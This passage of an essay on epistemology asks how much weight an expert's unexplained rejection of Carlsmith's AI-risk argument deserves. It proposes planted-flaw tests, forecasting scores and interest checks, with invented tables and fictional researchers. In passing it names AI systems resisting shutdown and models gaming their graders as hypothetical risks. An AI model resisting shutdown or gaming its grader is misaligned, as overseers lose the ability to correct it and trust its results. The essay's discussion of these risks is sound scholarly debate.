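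Caplan regards passing his ideological Turing test as a sign of objectivity and wisdom, which seems too generous. A doubter who passes knows what she is rejecting, but a good mimic could pass and still reject every argument of this sort out of habit. Failing can also mislead, because someone who is right about a subject may have only a rough idea of the many ways of being wrong about it. An AI system can now write a good summary for anyone who asks, so a doubter should restate the argument in conversation.

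*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) contains a harder exercise, a prompt in which an AI forecaster must argue as strongly as possible for a high probability and then attack every argument it has just made. A researcher who could both argue for and attack the case that AI will be disastrous in this way would clearly have engaged with it.

She can also give a probability for each premise. Carlsmith published his own numbers partly because he thought they would make disagreement more productive. Her numbers may show whether her doubt is concentrated on one premise or spread over several, which is more informative than "it's wrong". But she may make them up to fit a verdict she had already reached. One possible precaution is to ask first for her overall probability, then for her probability for each of the six premises, and two weeks later for the same in a version with three premises.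 If the totals come out at 1%, 2% and 30%, her numbers do not describe a settled opinion. A smaller discrepancy is acceptable, since Carlsmith warns that the answer may depend on the number of premises.

### Does her doubt follow the content?

The interviewing method that recovered the nurses' cues can also help show whether a doubter's feeling comes from experience. She may remember only the cases that make her look good, so the interviewer should check their outcomes if possible. Applying the method to AI risk arguments is a proposal.

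A planted-flaw test could separate her reaction to the reasoning from her reaction to the conclusion. It too is a proposal, which borrows the design of Evans and colleagues and the planted errors of the reviewing experiments. It could work like this:

1. **Write the pairs.** Someone takes six passages from arguments about AI risk and makes two copies of each. One copy in each pair contains a planted mistake. For instance, it might move without comment from "a system could gain by resisting shutdown" to "the system will resist shutdown", or count one experiment as two.
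2. **Keep the conclusions the same.** Both copies in a pair end in the same place. Three pairs end in catastrophe and three in reassurance.
3. **Check them.** A believer and a sceptic both confirm that the clean copy is better.
4. **Ask which copy is worse.** The researcher chooses one in each pair. She does not have to say why.

Someone who guesses has an 11% chance of getting at least five of the six right (7 of the 64 possible sets of answers). Disliking the conclusion doesn't help, because both copies share it. The test can show that her reaction changes when the reasoning gets worse, but not that her verdict on the original argument is right, because nobody knows whether that argument is sound.

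Any fault in Carlsmith's argument lies in a premise, so she, unlike the students in Plymouth, should be free to react to a dubious premise as well as to an invalid step. This makes it hard to write good planted mistakes. If they are all logical errors, a careful proofreader who knows nothing about AI will pass, while an engineer with a feel for how training goes wrong may not.

Failing to pick the worse of two copies is weak evidence that an expert is incompetent. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, researchers planted nine major errors in each of three papers and sent them to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal. The reviewers, more than 400 for each paper, found about three of the nine on average. Comparing two copies should be easier than finding an error in a single paper, but one poor result still doesn't justify dismissing an expert.

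### Could anything show her to be wrong?

Someone whose doubt depends on evidence should be able to say what evidence would change her mind. One useful format, from the same prompts for AI forecasters, is a neutral factual question whose answer is uncertain and would matter to the forecast. A researcher who trusts ordinary safety training might choose "Will independent testers find by the end of 2028 that standard safety training has stopped a leading model from simply pleasing its grader?" and say that a "no" would raise her probability of catastrophe from 1% to 5%.

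If an expert can name an event that would change her mind, her doubt probably depends on something outside herself. But she can also name an event she is certain will never happen, such as an AI system announcing that it has taken over, and so never risk having to change her mind. People may also misjudge how they will react, so she should write down the estimate she expects to give, and someone should ask her again once the outcome is known. An honest person whose doubt rests on a hundred small observations may be unable to name a single event that would change her mind.

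Predictions that others can score are the next step. The usual score is simple:

score = (probability given − outcome)²

Each prediction is scored by squaring the difference between the probability the expert gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so low scores are good. If she gives an event an 80% chance, she scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Her average over many predictions shows whether she does better than someone who assumes present trends will continue. Good scores on how models behave would support her judgment of how training works. They would give much less support to her judgment of whether humanity keeps control, since the 2022 forecasting tournament found almost no link between short-range accuracy and estimates of long-term risk.

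Goldman thinks past results may be a novice's best evidence, and he explains how novices can check them in a subject they don't understand. In 2001 only a specialist could work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can see whether it happens. A novice can therefore find out who was right without being able to judge how they made the prediction.

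For an AI researcher, the best track record would cover her past judgments of bold claims about AI, including some that came true. It also matters that she wrote her predictions down at the time, because people rarely remember being confidently wrong. Even a good record can mislead if it covers only claims about what AI could do and the claim at issue is about how governments will respond.

### What would it cost her to change her mind?

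Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He stresses that an interest can distort people's judgment even when they aren't lying.

A researcher with shares in an AI company may lose money if people come to think its products could end human control, and one who works on AI safety may lose her job if people decide the danger is imaginary. Social pressure can be just as strong. A young academic may fear that her colleagues will laugh if she takes extinction seriously, while someone at a safety organisation may fear what her colleagues will say if she stops taking it seriously. An expert who speaks against her own interest therefore deserves extra attention.

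An expert who has nothing to lose gives us one less reason to distrust her, but she may still lack skill. One who does have something to lose may still be right, and disqualifying everyone with an interest would leave hardly anyone who knows about AI to ask. Goldman also warns of biases that a whole field shares, which outsiders find hard to detect because each expert's colleagues sincerely confirm what she says. Another proposal is to compare her public answer with an anonymous one, which could reveal social pressure but not a prejudice she no longer notices.

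### Won't or can't?

A researcher who is unwilling to engage could pass these tests but declines to take them, while one who is unable to engage tries and fails. Observers often can't tell the two apart because neither produces an answer.

The practical way to tell unwillingness from inability is to make it easier to take part. The interviewer can offer to pay the researcher for her time, promise anonymity, cut the reading to five pages or let a sceptic run the session. If she then agrees and does well, her earlier silence was due to unwillingness. If she agrees and does badly, someone can spend an hour explaining the parts she didn't follow and then test her again with new material. An engineer who has never thought about how companies compete may do much better the second time. If she still can't tell a good passage from a bad one, her verdict on that part of the argument deserves no weight.

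If she keeps declining, there may be an innocent explanation. She may be busy, or get a dozen such requests a month. Her employer may forbid her to discuss risk in public. She may have seen a colleague's casual remark become a headline, or suspect that people who want her to fail wrote the test. People who expect to fail are presumably more likely to decline, so a refusal is evidence of inability, but only slight evidence. She has no obligation to take the test, but she can't expect others to change their minds because of a judgment she won't let anyone examine.

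### A worked example

Suppose all we know about a researcher is that she rejects Carlsmith's argument and names no flaw. The invented numbers in this table give a starting probability for each of four explanations, and the chance that someone of each kind passes the planted-flaw test by getting at least five pairs right. Declining the test counts as not passing.

| Explanation for her rejection | Before the test | Chance of passing | Before × chance | After a pass | After no pass |
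|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained intuition | 20% | 80% | 16% | 48% | 6% |
| Habitual dismissal | 40% | 20% | 8% | 24% | 48% |
| Unwillingness | 25% | 30% | 7.5% | 23% | 26% |
| Inability | 15% | 10% | 1.5% | 5% | 20% |

The fourth column adds up to 33%, the overall chance that she passes. Dividing each entry by that total gives the probabilities after a pass. Trained intuition was an unlikely explanation before the pass and is now the most likely one, but its probability is still slightly below half.

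Passing a second time, with new material, would raise the probability of trained intuition to 76% if the two results were independent. They would not be quite independent, because a habitual dismisser who passes once is probably one of the sharper ones and so more likely to pass again. The result also depends on the starting estimate, so someone who initially gave trained intuition only a 5% chance, and kept the other three explanations in proportion, should give it about 17% after one pass.

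Since more than one explanation can apply to the same researcher, it is better to run the test separately for the parts about training and the parts about institutions.

### Three researchers who say it is wrong

Wanda, Gareth and Pilar are fictional. Each has told a reporter that Carlsmith's argument is wrong, and none of them said why.

Wanda has spent fifteen years training models. She needs two attempts to restate the argument, and finds the second half dull. She gives a 25% chance to premise 3, that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive. She accepts the probabilities Carlsmith gave the other premises in 2021. She gets all six pairs about training right, but only three of the six about politics, no better than guessing. Asked for past cases, she describes two training problems that colleagues had called hopeless and that her team fixed within months,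 and one that she wrongly expected to be easy.

Her doubt looks like trained intuition, but only about premise 3. Replacing Carlsmith's 40% with her 25% lowers his 2021 total from about 5% to about 3%. So even someone who defers to her completely on the premise she knows best can't conclude from that that there is nothing to worry about. I suspect this is common.

Gareth is a well-known professor and by far the best talker of the three. He restates the argument so well that a believer asks for a copy, but he gets only three of six pairs right. When he reads passages one at a time, he objects to every passage that ends in catastrophe, flawed or not, and accepts two flawed ones that end in reassurance. He can't think of anything that would change his mind. Over thirty years he has been right about a lot of hype, but he was equally sure, wrongly, that AI would not win an Olympiad gold medal.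 Someone watching him debate would have rated him above Wanda. His rejection looks habitual, and it gives almost no new information to a listener who already knows that most predictions of doom are false.

Pilar runs a laboratory with forty people and does not answer the emails. For some months no one reaches a verdict on her, which is right. Then a former student offers her a short anonymous version of the test, and she takes it. She does poorly on both halves and cheerfully says that she works on image compression and never got past the first page of the argument. She had an innocent reason for refusing, but she was also unable to judge the argument. She could learn to, but until she does, her opinion of it is no better than that of any other intelligent person who has not read it.

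### A believer who cannot answer an objection

Duncan, also fictional, works for an organisation that campaigns for AI safety and thinks AI will probably end human control within ten years. A friend shows him Thorstad's argument that diminishing returns will keep AI from improving itself faster and faster. After studying it for a weekend, Duncan is sure it is wrong but cannot say where.

He should take the same tests, with Thorstad's argument in place of Carlsmith's. He should restate it to a sceptic's satisfaction, say which step he trusts least, and find the planted flaws. He should also name something that would make him less afraid. If he says that a slowdown in progress would only lead him to conclude that the danger had been postponed, he is in as weak a position as Gareth.

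Belief bias is likely to affect Duncan differently. He finds catastrophe the believable conclusion, so he is most at risk of accepting bad arguments for it, as 92% of students in the first Plymouth experiment accepted invalid arguments whose conclusions they believed. Giving him flawed passages that end in disaster, one at a time, and counting how many he accepts is therefore particularly useful. A sceptic should instead get reassuring passages with planted flaws, for the same reason.

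Duncan may also have a habit of expecting disaster. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* observes that people who foresee more risk from biological catastrophes also tend to foresee more from AI and nuclear weapons, even where the dangers seem unrelated. It suggests that specialists in a danger are more likely to be too pessimistic than superforecasters are to be too optimistic, partly because the specialists' work doesn't necessarily correct their pessimism. A more charitable explanation is that someone who thinks societies cope badly with emergencies has a good reason to worry about several of them at once. Duncan's record could help to show which is true of him. If he has predicted disaster from four other technologies and none has come, his alarm about AI is less informative than it would be from someone who is rarely alarmed.

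Suppose he does well on passages about how quickly AI improves, a subject on which he has made accurate predictions for years, but no better than chance on the rest. Then his feeling that Thorstad is wrong about diminishing returns deserves some weight, but that result adds no weight to his feeling that humanity will lose control.

### What a doubter who passes may claim

A researcher who passes may ask other people to give her judgment some weight, and it's possible to estimate how much. Consider again the invented expert with real discrimination, whose rejection divides the odds that a claim is true by 4.8. Suppose trained intuition would make our researcher as good as that, and that under any of the other three explanations she would have rejected the argument whether it was sound or not. Then the force of her rejection depends on how likely it is that trained intuition lies behind it:

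| Probability that her doubt is trained intuition | Her rejection divides the odds by |
|---|---|
| 20% (before the test) | 1.2 |
| 48% (after one pass) | 1.6 |
| 76% (after two independent passes) | 2.5 |
| 100% | 4.8 |

A listener who had given the argument a 10% chance of being sound should lower this to about 6.5% after one pass on the test. This change is small, but larger than was warranted before the test. If she has also searched hard for a flaw and found none, that should raise her estimate.

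She may hold her own view more firmly than that if she has private reasons, such as results she isn't allowed to publish, but merely feeling sure doesn't count as one.

An expert who rejects an argument without naming a flaw can't say that she has refuted it. A rebuttal gives people a reason they can examine and pass on, and the reason still holds if its author turns out to be biased or leaves the field. Her judgment has only the weight that her skill gives it, and none if that skill turns out not to cover the premise in question. She also can't tell believers that they must now prove their case to her satisfaction, since she hasn't given them an objection to answer.

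If her unease centres on one premise, though, she can tell other people where to look. When an experienced nurse said that a baby looked wrong, a doctor could order a blood test without believing her. Wanda's doubt about premise 3 could likewise give experimenters a reason to try building a system that is both safe and attractive to deploy, and to see how much harder it is.
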